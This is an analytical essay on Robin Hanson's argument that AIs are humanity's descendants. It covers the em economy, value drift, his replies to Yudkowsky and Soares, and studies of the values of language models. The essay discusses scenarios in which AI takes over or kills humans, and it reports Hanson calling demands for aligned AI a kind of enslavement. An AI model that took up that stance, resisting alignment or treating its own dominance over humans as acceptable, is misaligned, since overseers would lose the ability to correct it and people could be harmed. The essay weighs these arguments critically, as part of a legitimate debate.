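# Robin Hanson on AI Descendants, Partiality and Successors with Different Values

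## Hanson's claim and the world of The Age of Em

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University who argues that advanced artificial intelligences will be humanity's descendants, and that people should judge them roughly as they would other descendants. Before becoming an economist, he worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, as he recalls in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science and early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He has published much of his thinking about the future on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

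His claim is easy to overstate. Hanson doesn't say that parents are wrong to teach their children values. He says that people who demand assured agreement between an AI descendant's values and their own are demanding something no generation has ever had. An early version is his 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had urged the world to learn how to give AIs stable, desirable goals before making them much more capable. Hanson answered that parents have always tried to imprint their values on their children, "with modest success", and that the two writers wanted progress to wait for "total value control". He called this position value totalitarianism, though he also admitted that it belonged among the responses worth considering. (The person who later reposted the comment was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon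 would reject the description.)

Hanson was still making this claim in September 2025, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, and by then he had added three others: that human values will change as much as AI values will, that AIs are descendants in the sense that matters to natural selection, and that favouring human values is a prejudice against the strange. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

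His most detailed picture of strange descendants contains hardly any AI of the present kind. The minds in it are copies of human ones.

### How the em economy works

An em, short for emulation, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines technicians who scan a brain, record the features of its cells and the connections among them, and run a computer model that processes signals in the same way. They need to know how the cells behave but not how the whole brain produces a thought, so they can copy a mind long before they can redesign one. Hanson guesses that ems will arrive within roughly a century, and he applies ordinary economics, physics and social science to ask what would follow.

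A firm trains one em for a job and copies it a million times, and every copy starts with the same memories and skills. If the job pays ten times what it costs to rent the computer, somebody can profit by running another copy. Each new worker pushes the wage down until one more copy would barely cover the cost of its own hardware. Hanson estimates that this happens early, with nearly all wages falling to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people's scans are competing for work and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. Most humans before industry lived similarly close to subsistence. An em on such a wage lives in a beautiful virtual world and never goes hungry or cold, but it exists only while someone pays for its computer.

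Ems also run at different speeds, which in the book's opening chapters range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, with cost proportional to speed. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and if it needs a robot body, one that is two millimetres tall feels natural to it. The economy doubles every month or so because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines. This pace seems frenzied to an ordinary human, but a typical em experiences a calendar month as more than eighty years, so its world seems to change more slowly than ours does to us, and an era of one or two calendar years feels like millennia.

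An employer who can copy anybody will copy the best, so most ems descend from the thousand or so humans most suited to em jobs, people Hanson likens to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. They work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and they love their jobs. At any moment, most of them are "spurs", copies that split off to do a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's ending only as a question of whether they want to remember those hours. Ems who find the prospect horrifying will have fewer copies.

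Hanson predicts that poverty will lead ems to prize work, order, honour, hierarchy and religion more than people in rich countries do now, and to care less about leisure, travel, sharing and variety. Their attitudes to sex stay relaxed. Biological humans can't earn wages in this world, but they own assets in an economy that doubles monthly, and Hanson pictures most of them in comfortable retirement far from the em cities. Ems are grateful to them but don't greatly respect them. The hope is that ems will leave humans' savings alone because everyone relies on the same laws, which is why people today seldom rob pensioners.

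### Foragers, farmers and industrial people

Hanson judges how much could change by how much has changed already. He divides the human past into three eras and treats the em era as a fourth.

| Era | Rough start | Doubling time | Typical community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years (population) | 20 to 50 people |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years (population) | 500 to 2,000 |
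| Industry | A few hundred years ago | 15 years (production) | 100,000 to 10 million |
| Ems | Within a century or so | About a month | About a trillion |

Hanson gets the figure of a trillion by extending a pattern he noticed but can't explain, in which the size of each era's communities is about the square of the previous era's. He calls such extrapolations "clearly fantastic" and says they rest on a handful of data points. His argument about values doesn't depend on the extrapolations being exact.

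People in each era came to approve of things that earlier people had disliked. Foragers shared big game and enforced norms against bragging and open domination. Farmers introduced class, slavery, organised war, stronger property rights and moralising gods, and they disapproved more of sex outside marriage. Hanson thinks much of this felt wrong to people with instincts shaped by foraging, but that heavy social pressure, through conformity and religion, made them do it anyway. As industry made people rich, the pressure eased and they drifted back toward forager tastes for leisure, tolerance and self-direction, except at work, where they accept more ranking and more orders than most farmers would have. Hanson expects ems to resemble farmers because ems are poor again.

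Modern readers usually call the last of these shifts moral progress. Hanson warns that new attitudes come "less than you think from moral progress" and more from people adapting to new circumstances, so a farmer, a forager and an em would each tell a similar story about their own ways. In the Overcoming Bias post *On Disowning Descendants*, he compares a reader judging a future era to a parent thinking of disowning a child. Such a parent should first look closely at the child's life and ask whether the betrayed value was a core one or just an opinion picked up along the way. Hanson says he "cannot confidently say you are wrong" if you study the em world from its residents' side and still want to disown it.

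Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan doubted this account of history. Writing on Econlib (2016), Caplan saw "a largely constant human nature" across the centuries and found Shakespeare's characters more credible than those of modern fiction. The two partly address different questions, since Caplan's evidence is about motive and character, while Hanson's is mostly about norms, such as who may own whom. A modern reader can understand a Roman slaveholder and still be appalled by him. But if deep motives stay the same while norms change, past eras are weaker evidence that a future mind might want something no human has ever wanted.

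### Why ems are a useful middle case

Ems are an intermediate case between children and programmed machines. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that a program's desires come from whoever writes it, whereas ems inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" and so keep mostly the human range of desires. An em also remembers a human childhood. An objection to the em world therefore can't be that somebody built an alien mind and failed to give it human feelings.

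Yet the em world could end up very different from ours. Selection would leave nearly all ems as copies of a thousand unusual people, poverty would change their culture, and engineers would alter their minds slightly. Hanson expects these alterations to be limited, because the brain is too interconnected for anyone to remove a major human capacity and still have a good worker. He thinks ems are more likely to keep their capacities but lose some of their inclinations, such as those toward art, sex or parenting.

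The em case therefore helps to sort out worries about AI. Someone who would hate the em future as much as a future of programmed AIs is objecting to change or competition, which Hanson addresses directly with his comparison to earlier generations. Someone who could accept ems but not programmed AIs is objecting to something about where the minds came from. A commenter under the 2012 exchange took this second view, saying that AIs built from scratch have a "value loading problem" that ems don't, because someone has to get human values into the machine. The em scenario can't be used to answer this objection, since ems start with human values.

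The scenario has aged badly as a forecast in one respect. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. In 2023 he wrote in his Overcoming Bias post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that large language models roughly pass the Turing test. Nobody had emulated a human brain by then. The book is therefore more useful as a thought experiment about descendants than as a forecast of which ones are coming.

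### Scott Alexander's objection

Reviewers tended to admire the book and argue with it. Anders Sandberg predicted in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that it would become a classic, largely because it offers so much to disagree with. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest moral objection in his *Book Review* (2016) on Slate Star Codex.

Alexander grants that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, and that it is hard to fault, on utilitarian grounds, a world of people who are happy working eighteen hours a day. He also praises Hanson for describing future values that offend, since most people who say they welcome value change are picturing descendants slightly more progressive than themselves. But Alexander denies that this obliges him to approve, and points out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment. He writes that his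 values may be "provincial and arbitrary", but they are his, and he would make great sacrifices to defend them.

Alexander's other argument is about where competition leads. He asks the reader to imagine a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines, one profitable step at a time, until it makes batteries only for trucks that supply other such companies. Growth continues, but nobody is left to benefit from it. Alexander calls this endpoint the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the philosopher Nick Land, and he sees the em era as an early stage of it. Ems can't get sick from a drug's effects on the body, so employers could keep them on the equivalent of a permanent stimulant. Employers could also control an em's reward centre. He thinks these methods, if taken far enough, would produce a worker who never has or wants a thought unrelated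 to the task, and that it would then hardly matter that the mind began as a person.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He read Alexander as expressing a forager's preference for leisure, so strong that he saw no value in people absorbed in their work. Hanson found this odd, since Alexander had a demanding medical job and wrote long essays in his spare time. He also disputed the prediction, arguing that human habits survived because they were useful, so a competitive economy has reason to repurpose them. He said that workers who take breaks get more done, and that those whose minds wander notice hidden problems. Workers who attend only to their task, he added, often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships, which love and sex can help to form and maintain. Hanson limited this argument to the early em era and offered no "long term assurances".

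This is a fair answer to the claim that ems would soon turn into mindless cogs, but a weaker answer to the worry about gradual change. A commenter under the reply noted that a slightly more efficient em could be copied across a whole industry, so even a 10 percent saving in processing power would pay for a lot of research into modified minds. A thousand modifications in a row might not leave a recognisable person, even if each one did on its own. The reply also does not address the reward switch, where the worry is about who controls the worker and has little to do with leisure. Alexander is willing to defend his own values simply because they are his, and Hanson had already conceded in the post on disowning that he could not call such a person mistaken.

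In an Econlib exchange of June 2016, Caplan got Hanson to rate possible futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the em stage, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of lasting, and lowered the score only to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan replied that the extinction of mankind would be the worst thing that ever happened and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson protested that a tenth of a point is a "HUGE harm" when the scale covers the value of the whole future. That is true, but on his numbers a world that gains ems and loses every biological human a year later is still more than twice as good as one in which humans never develop AI and die out naturally.

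### Alignment and foom

Alignment, a term from the AI debate that recurs in Hanson's later essays, means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or humans in general, want. Hanson describes it with open hostility. In the Quillette essay, he says those who insist on "aligned" AIs are asking for minds "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". The strength of his point depends on how strictly one reads the word. If an aligned descendant must do exactly what its ancestors would have wanted, forever, then no human generation has been aligned and Hanson's point is nearly self-evident. But if it only has to share enough with its elders not to kill them, most children in history have qualified, and asking the same of an AI seems much less tyrannical.

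Foom is a scenario in which one AI makes itself smarter, uses the added intelligence to find further improvements, and overpowers everyone else before they can respond. In the version Hanson argues against, the AI's goals also change as it improves, so people can learn little about the later system by testing the early one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson explained that if this jump might come at any time and nobody can influence the outcome afterwards, all the safety work has to be done beforehand.

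He accepts that inference but doubts the premise, because innovation mostly comes from many small gains spread over many organisations. Firms are already more capable than any single person, and they improve themselves all the time without taking over the world. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), a conversation with Richard Hanania, he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1 percent. He had compared the idea to a comic-book villain's plot in *The Age of Em*. This annoyed Alexander, who thought a fast takeoff no stranger than civilisation passing from humans to ems within a year or two.

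The em world is nearly the opposite of foom, with a vast number of minds that trade, compete and check one another. Human retirement depends on that arrangement. In his 2023 post on fear of the future, Hanson grants that a single AI that outgrew everyone would be less likely to respect the property of the humans it had made obsolete.

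## Will human values change as much as AI values?

Hanson expects that they will, given enough time. In his 2012 comment he took a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon worried about machines that would surpass humans at manufacturing, science and strategy, and so would have no reason to bargain with them. He swapped the words "machines" and "AI" for "descendants". The passage read just as well, and he concluded that the worry was about powerful successors with different values, whatever they were made of. In his 2023 post on fear of the future he returned to the argument and put a number on it. Taken together, the two versions have four premises:

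1. Humans are culturally very plastic, so the same kind of brain can support very different ways of living and very different values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. Past trends and economic theory suggest that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.
4. Lifespans are constant or growing, so people will live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike.

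If the first three are true, our descendants will probably have very different values even if nobody builds an AI. The fourth means that some of us may live long enough to object to those values.

Suppose someone has 50 years left to live, and change runs at 50 times today's pace throughout. That person would see as much change as 2,500 years would bring at today's pace.

This sum assumes that the acceleration starts at once. If it came when the person had ten years left, the total would be 40 + 500, or 540 years' worth of change. The sum also assumes that changes add up, although Hanson himself says industrial people have drifted partway back to forager tastes. If each year's change went in a random direction, 2,500 years of change would typically move values only as far as 50 years of change in one direction. Finally, the sum assumes that values keep pace with the economy however fast it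 grows, which can't be literally true for long. With a doubling every 15 years, 2,500 years of growth contains about 167 doublings, enough to multiply output by roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. The example shows how one lifetime could contain more change than any earlier one, but it doesn't predict that one will.

### How good are the premises?

Hanson supports the first two premises with his history of foragers and farmers and with a list of things people have stopped caring about. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several of Hanson's conversations on the subject, including one with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value. Hanson's list for Mowshowitz included worship of the old gods, respect for lineage and elders, and deference to authority. Mowshowitz thought an ancient Greek would approve of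 much of the modern world after getting over the shock. He argued that someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons could stop without changing what they ultimately wanted. Hanson replied that most people don't see their attitudes to marriage, war or death as practical. He added that argument rarely changes values and that people instead go along with changes in the world.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, agrees with part of this. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, or that slavery and epidemic disease would follow, and he doubts that any generation gets to choose the future while competition is strong. But he thinks technology has changed the world much more than drifting values have. Asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, he answered, "Certainly not". Hanson's argument depends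 on changes in what people want, and much of history is evidence only of changes in how they live.

The third premise is the most doubtful. By Hanson's figures, the growth rate rose about 250-fold from foraging to farming and about 67-fold from farming to industry. Another fiftyfold jump would fit that pattern, but two earlier jumps are weak evidence for it. Caplan, on Econlib, expected zoning, scarce resources and slow human labour to limit growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

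A further difficulty is that the expected speed-up depends on AI or ems. Hanson explains in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that a typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The economy can't double that fast because factories can't make workers, and the human population takes decades to double. Once factories can make human-level AIs, the economy's doubling time could fall from 15 years to a few months, a speed-up of more than 60 times. Yet Hanson presents his argument about descendants as one that holds even if we ignore AI. Without AI or ems, it isn't clear what would make human culture change fifty times faster, and people might go on changing at about the present rate. The claim that human values will change as much as AI values is therefore largely a claim about ems.

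### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Hanson replied the same day. In his paraphrase, they argue that you can't infer much about what a mind will want in new conditions from the process that shaped it. Evolution gave humans appetites that served survival and reproduction, but humans now enjoy sucralose and have sex with contraception. They conclude that nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, and that most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares add that joyful minds are rare among possible minds, so the AIs that replaced us would probably have little value of their own.

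Hanson answers that these arguments "prove way too much" because they apply to any future creatures that selection or training has changed, once we divide them into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be stronger than we are. The same reasoning would imply that they will kill us, so we must prevent them from existing. Almost nobody accepts this about their own great-grandchildren, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain how AIs differ.

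He also doubts three of their premises. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, though he gives no argument for this. He thinks we can probably learn something about what a mind will want later from how it was trained. He doubts that all influence has to come early, since people might watch AIs for a long time and reward the behaviour they like.

When Vasco Grilo reposted the essay, Falk Lieder and Erich Grunewald debated the second doubt. Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution builds crude detectors for useful things such as calories, and a new stimulus can trigger them. Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. Both seem right, which would make a future mind partly predictable. That is too predictable for Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest claims, but less predictable than a cautious person would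 want. On the third doubt, Grilo quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and companies decide which models to release, so selection can favour friendliness as long as humans control it, though a foom would end that control.

But Hanson's paraphrase leaves out how different Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI minds to be. In a passage he quotes himself, they predict a psychology "almost absolutely different from anything that humans evolved". A great-grandchild is born with a human brain and human appetites, which tell us a lot about what it will want. This is the difference Hanson was asking for, and his charge succeeds only if culture can override most of what the brain supplies. He seems to have noticed this, because he added a note the same day saying he suspected they treat culture as minor relative to DNA.

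### Could AI values range further?

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pressed this point in another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrased. She distinguished instrumental values, which change a lot, from core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, which have changed much less. Biology may hold humans to those core values, whereas an AI could want anything. A commenter under the 2012 exchange argued more bluntly that earlier generations disagreed about which god to believe in and which enemies to kill, but that wanting to turn the Earth and its occupants into computers would be a break with all of that.

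Hanson denied that the core is so stable, saying that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us. He also doubted that anyone can say where the core is. You might not mind losing a particular song if hip hop survives, or losing hip hop if music survives, or even losing music if people still enjoy something difficult and expressive in its place. He found no principle for deciding where to stop. When Grace worried about AIs that want only profit, he pointed out that people want profit too, and don't know whether they want it in order to be liked or the other way round.

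Grace said that a world where the only thing that happens is that a number in a ledger gets bigger is missing whatever she cares about, even if she isn't sure what that is. People can often recognise a clear case without being able to say exactly where the boundary is. Hanson suggested that such worlds were unlikely, because customers who care whether their AIs have experiences would pay for ones that do. Grace thought some customers might prefer AIs without experiences.

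Hanson has a better argument about which AIs people will actually build. In *On Value Drift*, a post quoted in the discussion under bgarfinkel's note, he grants that AIs not based on brains could in principle have any possible values. In the shorter run, though, he expects them to take on social roles close to those of humans. He told Grace that companies will make AIs act as if they share our values because such AIs sell. He said children acquire values in much the same way, when adults press them to act as if they already had those values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point in a conversation with Hanson. He didn't know what a "random" point in the space of values would mean, and thought the values that matter are those of the AIs we are likely to create.

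This helps Hanson with early AIs. He reasonably complains that critics compare very-far-future AIs with today's humans, when they should compare both at the same date. But he has already granted that at late dates AI values could in principle be anything, so he needs human values to range about as widely. His evidence for that comes entirely from creatures with one kind of brain. History can show that human values vary a great deal, but not that they vary as much as the values of minds with a different biology or none. In 2023 Hanson said that people who expect human descendants to stay closer to us than AIs can't explain much about why, but shared biology is at least the beginning of an explanation.

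### Is the difference speed?

Aaronson thought people could accept a change of 1 percent per generation even if it eventually led somewhere very strange. He worried more about an abrupt takeover, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever was replacing them. Hanson answers that he expects human culture to change quickly too, and that he isn't sure "why I should care about clock time" rather than the number of events that the key creatures experience.

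Counting events makes sense for fast minds such as ems, but it is no comfort to a human who lives through the same changes at ordinary speed. Hanson told Mowshowitz that change wouldn't happen faster than we could adapt. Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said the dominant actors in the economy. He forecasts that those actors will no longer be biological humans.

His other answer depends on when AI arrives. If it is a century away, human culture has a century to become strange on its own. Hanson has long expected that sort of delay. In 1983 he left graduate school for Silicon Valley because of some impressive AI demonstrations, but he later decided that such demonstrations appear every decade and mean little. When the image generator DALL-E was still news, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI, said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years, and offered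 to bet on it. In his August 2023 essay for Quillette, he wrote that AIs were still "at least decades" from being able to replace humans on most job tasks.

This forecast has fared badly since then. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent by November 2026. This doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of what people are paid for, because remote freelance projects leave out physical work and jobs that depend on years inside one organisation. Hanson also prefers a different measure, how much the economy pays AI compared with human workers, and in 2019 he suggested to AI Impacts that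 somebody track the automation of American jobs. Still, a rise of nearly 39 points in thirteen months makes "at least decades" hard to defend.

Hanson's comparison between AI values and future human values is also weaker if AIs that can do most work arrive within a few years. We would then have to compare their values with those of humans a few years from now, which won't have changed much. Hanson could be right about how far human values will have changed by 2300, but that would still be a poor guide to 2030.

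### Would successors kill us?

Children usually outlive their parents and become stronger than them, yet rarely kill them. The commenter who objected under the 2012 exchange thought this was why so few parents demand total control over their children's values. Hanson argues that anyone who thinks AIs are much more dangerous than human descendants must also think that human descendants would be much less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even after culture sped up enormously. He asks how sure they are of that.

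Hanson himself hopes that law will protect humans from AIs, as he did for the retired humans of the em world. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he says economists think workers leave retirees and their property alone mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because anyone who joins one successful grab could be the target of the next. Altruism matters less. AIs that live under the same laws as humans would have similar reasons to behave. He admits that "grabby" revolutions have happened before and could happen again, with or without AI. He also warns against enslaving AIs that might resent it, since a revolt could be very destructive and humans would give up little by freeing them.

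Property rights protect people who have property, and most people own little of what an AI economy would need. Hanson recognizes this, and writes that if AI suddenly took over the economy, almost everyone would lose most of their wealth along with their wages, and most humans might starve unless charity was sufficient. He proposes "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as hardware, energy and land, but only if AI had suddenly taken most jobs. The idea is sensible, but it depends on people buying the policy in time and on courts enforcing it afterwards.

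Caplan used Hanson's own numbers to attack the legal argument. On Econlib he supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything humans own, and calculated a risk of around 40 percent per human year. That figure assumes about a hundred em generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 of their years, there would be only forty, and the annual risk would be about 18 percent, which is still very dangerous for someone planning a long retirement. Hanson could object that the risks aren't independent, since each generation inherits laws that it has reasons to keep. But he conceded in 2023 that a peaceful retirement is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would now.

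When a reader of Hanson's blog argued that dominant digital cultures would wipe out humans to get their resources, Hanson answered that industrial society isn't exterminating traditional farmers and that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. The reader called this a very technical statement and said that foragers had survived mostly in places that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want. If that is right, the precedent is a poor one for humans, who already occupy the places worth having. Hanson's legal argument doesn't rely on this precedent, since foragers mostly had no standing in the farmers' courts. Much then depends on whether AIs would still treat humans as parties to the law once they no longer needed them.

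### Turning the comparison round

If Hanson is right that human values would have changed just as much without AI, we should worry about both kinds of change equally, but not necessarily less about either. Someone horrified by an AI future who learns that the human future would be just as strange could reasonably be horrified by both. Mowshowitz noticed this in the conversation that Lantz paraphrased. He remarked that Hanson already believed the things Mowshowitz usually had to persuade people of, and that most people who believed them would oppose AI.

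Hanson replied that most people would oppose all large change if they could foresee it, and that we are here because our ancestors couldn't. He wanted to bet against such people, though he said this wasn't quite the same as being confident they were wrong. He had told Grace that he instead feared a civilisation that controls its descendants so tightly that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. In Quillette, he conceded that past change may have turned out well by luck and that a proposal to stop changing might be worth considering, but said AI wasn't the fundamental problem.

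Hanson also worries about how humans are changing. He now thinks that modern culture is drifting in ways that make it worse at sustaining itself. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he is more hopeful if human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls, because competition among them might correct the problem. Someone could agree with him about cultural drift and still doubt that this competition would correct it.

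In the 2012 comment, Hanson also gave a practical reason to treat the two kinds of change differently. He observed that any plan to settle descendants' values in advance seems to require AI with a transparent design. He doubted that the plan was feasible even with such AI, and he disliked the concentration of power it would take. But nobody can program a grandchild's goals, so people who fear human and machine descendants equally might still put most of their effort into the machines, where it has some chance of working.

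## Are AIs our descendants, and should that matter?

Hanson's comparison between AIs and grandchildren would be stronger if AIs really were our descendants, and he insists that they literally are. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he takes the word from the general theory of natural selection, which Darwin worked out without knowing about DNA. Selection favours things that tend to cause later things that resemble them and share that tendency, so such things spread wherever they can. Hanson calls the later things descendants of the earlier ones. In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said more simply that a descendant is something in the future that shares features with you because you caused it to have them.

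A biological child fits this definition, and so does an apprentice who copies your way of working. Hanson says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans have evolved mostly through this sort of copying, which he calls cultural evolution.

The word "descendants" matters to Hanson because he thinks evolved creatures are wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones such as cousins, but indulge their descendants, even strange ones. No AI can rival us yet, and if one ever can, it will be because people made it. Yet people who worry about AI often picture an alien armada on its way from another star, he told Info-Tech Research Group.

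A descendant can still become a rival. A grown son may compete with his father for the family farm, and a powerful AI would exist alongside the people who made it. Someone who accepts that AIs are descendants could still want to know, before building one, what living alongside it would be like.

### Pebbles, novels and children

The definition is very broad, and Hanson accepts the odd results. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, the pebbles are technically your descendants, but they aren't worth much because they share almost nothing with you and friction soon stops them. He thinks descendants most deserve indulgence when they inherit more of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread in many different circumstances. He discusses every case in the table except the child, but he doesn't consider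 how much harm each might do.

| Case | What it inherits from you | Can its line continue? | Harm to your other descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicked pebbles | A direction of motion | No | Almost none |
| Nuclear bomb | Almost nothing | No, the cascade soon ends | Enormous |
| Computer virus | The instructions you wrote | Briefly, or longer if its copies can change | Some |
| Novel | Some of your ideas and style | Only while people read and write | Usually none |
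| Biological child | Half your DNA and much of your culture | Yes | Usually little |
| Advanced AI | Much of your culture, but no DNA | Yes, if AIs can build AIs | Unknown |

Hanson concludes that advanced AIs are likely to be "extra worthy descendants". He says they are already inheriting almost everything in our culture that they can, and may often have bodies like ours. He calls DNA a temporary choice. This has some merit, since your share of a descendant's DNA halves on average with each generation. A descendant ten generations away would get about a thousandth of its DNA from you. But that descendant would still have a human brain and human appetites, because other people's DNA supplies those just as well.

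His conclusion also leaves out one of his own criteria, which is whether an AI harms our other descendants. An AI that killed humans would harm them more than anything else could, so it would score very badly on that criterion. It might still score extremely well on spreading, and he gives no rule for trading the two off. In the Info-Tech interview, he agreed that it would be pretty bad if AI killed off humans. Whether AIs are worthy descendants therefore depends partly on whether they would kill us, which Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about.

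### Culture as "genes"

Hanson made the argument most forcefully in his August 2023 Quillette essay, "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children". The phrase "mind children" comes from the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. Hanson defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. He says most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. He argues that people want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving AIs tendencies toward awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, music, markets, law, democracy, inquiry and liberty. AIs will then pass these on to the AIs they help to build. He calls an instinct to fight such descendants because they are strange "a huge evolutionary mistake".

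Hanson compares humans and AIs to people on Earth and people in space. He thinks it would be a mistake to forbid anyone to leave Earth on the grounds that space is much bigger and its people will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Before any space people exist, he argues, both groups are equally our descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to side with one against the other. He grants that once both exist, each might sensibly promote its own side.

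But by then Earth might be too weak for this to help, so people who expect to be on Earth's side have a reason to act early. Hanson also makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. With AI, that exception could cover almost everybody. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Defy Your Neck Hairs*, an Overcoming Bias post in which Hanson urges people not to trust their instinctive fear of creatures very unlike themselves. The reader asked how people would feel if everyone on Earth were going to descend from one family of a different ethnicity and culture.

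Hanson can answer that AIs learn from the whole of human culture rather than from one family. This claim is partly empirical, and researchers have begun to test a similar one.

### What trained models inherit

In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models, using 625 scenarios. They scored the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, on ten basic values such as power, tradition and benevolence, then compared the two. Because a model's answers vary from one query to the next, they treated each model as a spread of answers, much as they would treat a country.

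They then measured how far they would have to move and reshape one spread of answers to match another. By this measure, the two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart. Most of the models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. About 92 percent of the squared distance came from the squared gap between the averages, and the rest came from differences in spread. Each model's answers also tended to cluster tightly. Of the 21 models that the researchers describe in detail, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of the people in any single country.

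These results are mixed for Hanson. The models express values that people recognise, but as a group they express a much narrower range than humans do. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which deliberately makes models stable and controllable. The study can't rule out stranger values, because its questions place every answer on a scale of human values. Questionnaire answers also don't show how a much more capable AI would act.

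Models may also inherit more from some people than from others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of five GPT models whose values closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. This is compatible with the finding that most models are far from every country, because even the nearest country can still be far away.

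The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey complained that Hanson and his opponents both talk as if AIs must be either entirely our descendants or not our descendants. In *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (Bayesian Investor, 2023), he writes that he cares how much of his "genes", including culture, ends up in AIs. If developers give AIs whatever values are easiest to implement, he doesn't count those AIs as descendants. If the values come from a few influential people, he feels some approval because people like him are reproducing, but he worries somewhat that the AIs will be too much like them and not enough like him. He compares this to a father who wants to know whether the child he is supporting is his. Hanson's definition allows for degrees of descent, since inheriting more features is one of his criteria, but that makes "AIs are our descendants" a much weaker claim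 than it sounds.

### Whose line is it?

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (On Memetics, 2024) makes a sharper objection to Hanson's broad use of "genes". It distinguishes DNA genes from memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. A human carries several lines of inheritance, and what helps one can destroy another. AIs may carry on our memes while our DNA dies out. The post argues that people who object to this are not making an evolutionary mistake, because they are siding with one lineage against a competing one.

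Hanson is right that selection doesn't need DNA. The Benedictine order has lasted about fifteen centuries on the labour of celibate monks, who pass on a way of life by recruiting other people's children. But the order also illustrates the objection. A young man's decision to become a monk can be a success for the order and the end of his parents' family line, and evolutionary theory can't tell the parents which of these to care about. The same is true of a future in which human culture continues without humans. (The blogger also says that Hanson's scheme would make excreted gut bacteria our descendants. This is less persuasive, since we don't cause the bacteria to resemble us.)

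When the Info-Tech interviewer suggested that "blood of your blood" differs from something you create, Hanson replied that humans became powerful by inventing new ways to pass things on. He had said earlier that we readily embrace our ancestors, although they might not embrace us if they saw that we had abandoned their gods and traditions. He expects AIs to see themselves as human in the same way. That may be so, but claiming the Romans as ancestors does nothing for the Romans. Humans would still be alive in the AI era, and how AIs treated them would matter more than whether AIs claimed them as ancestors.

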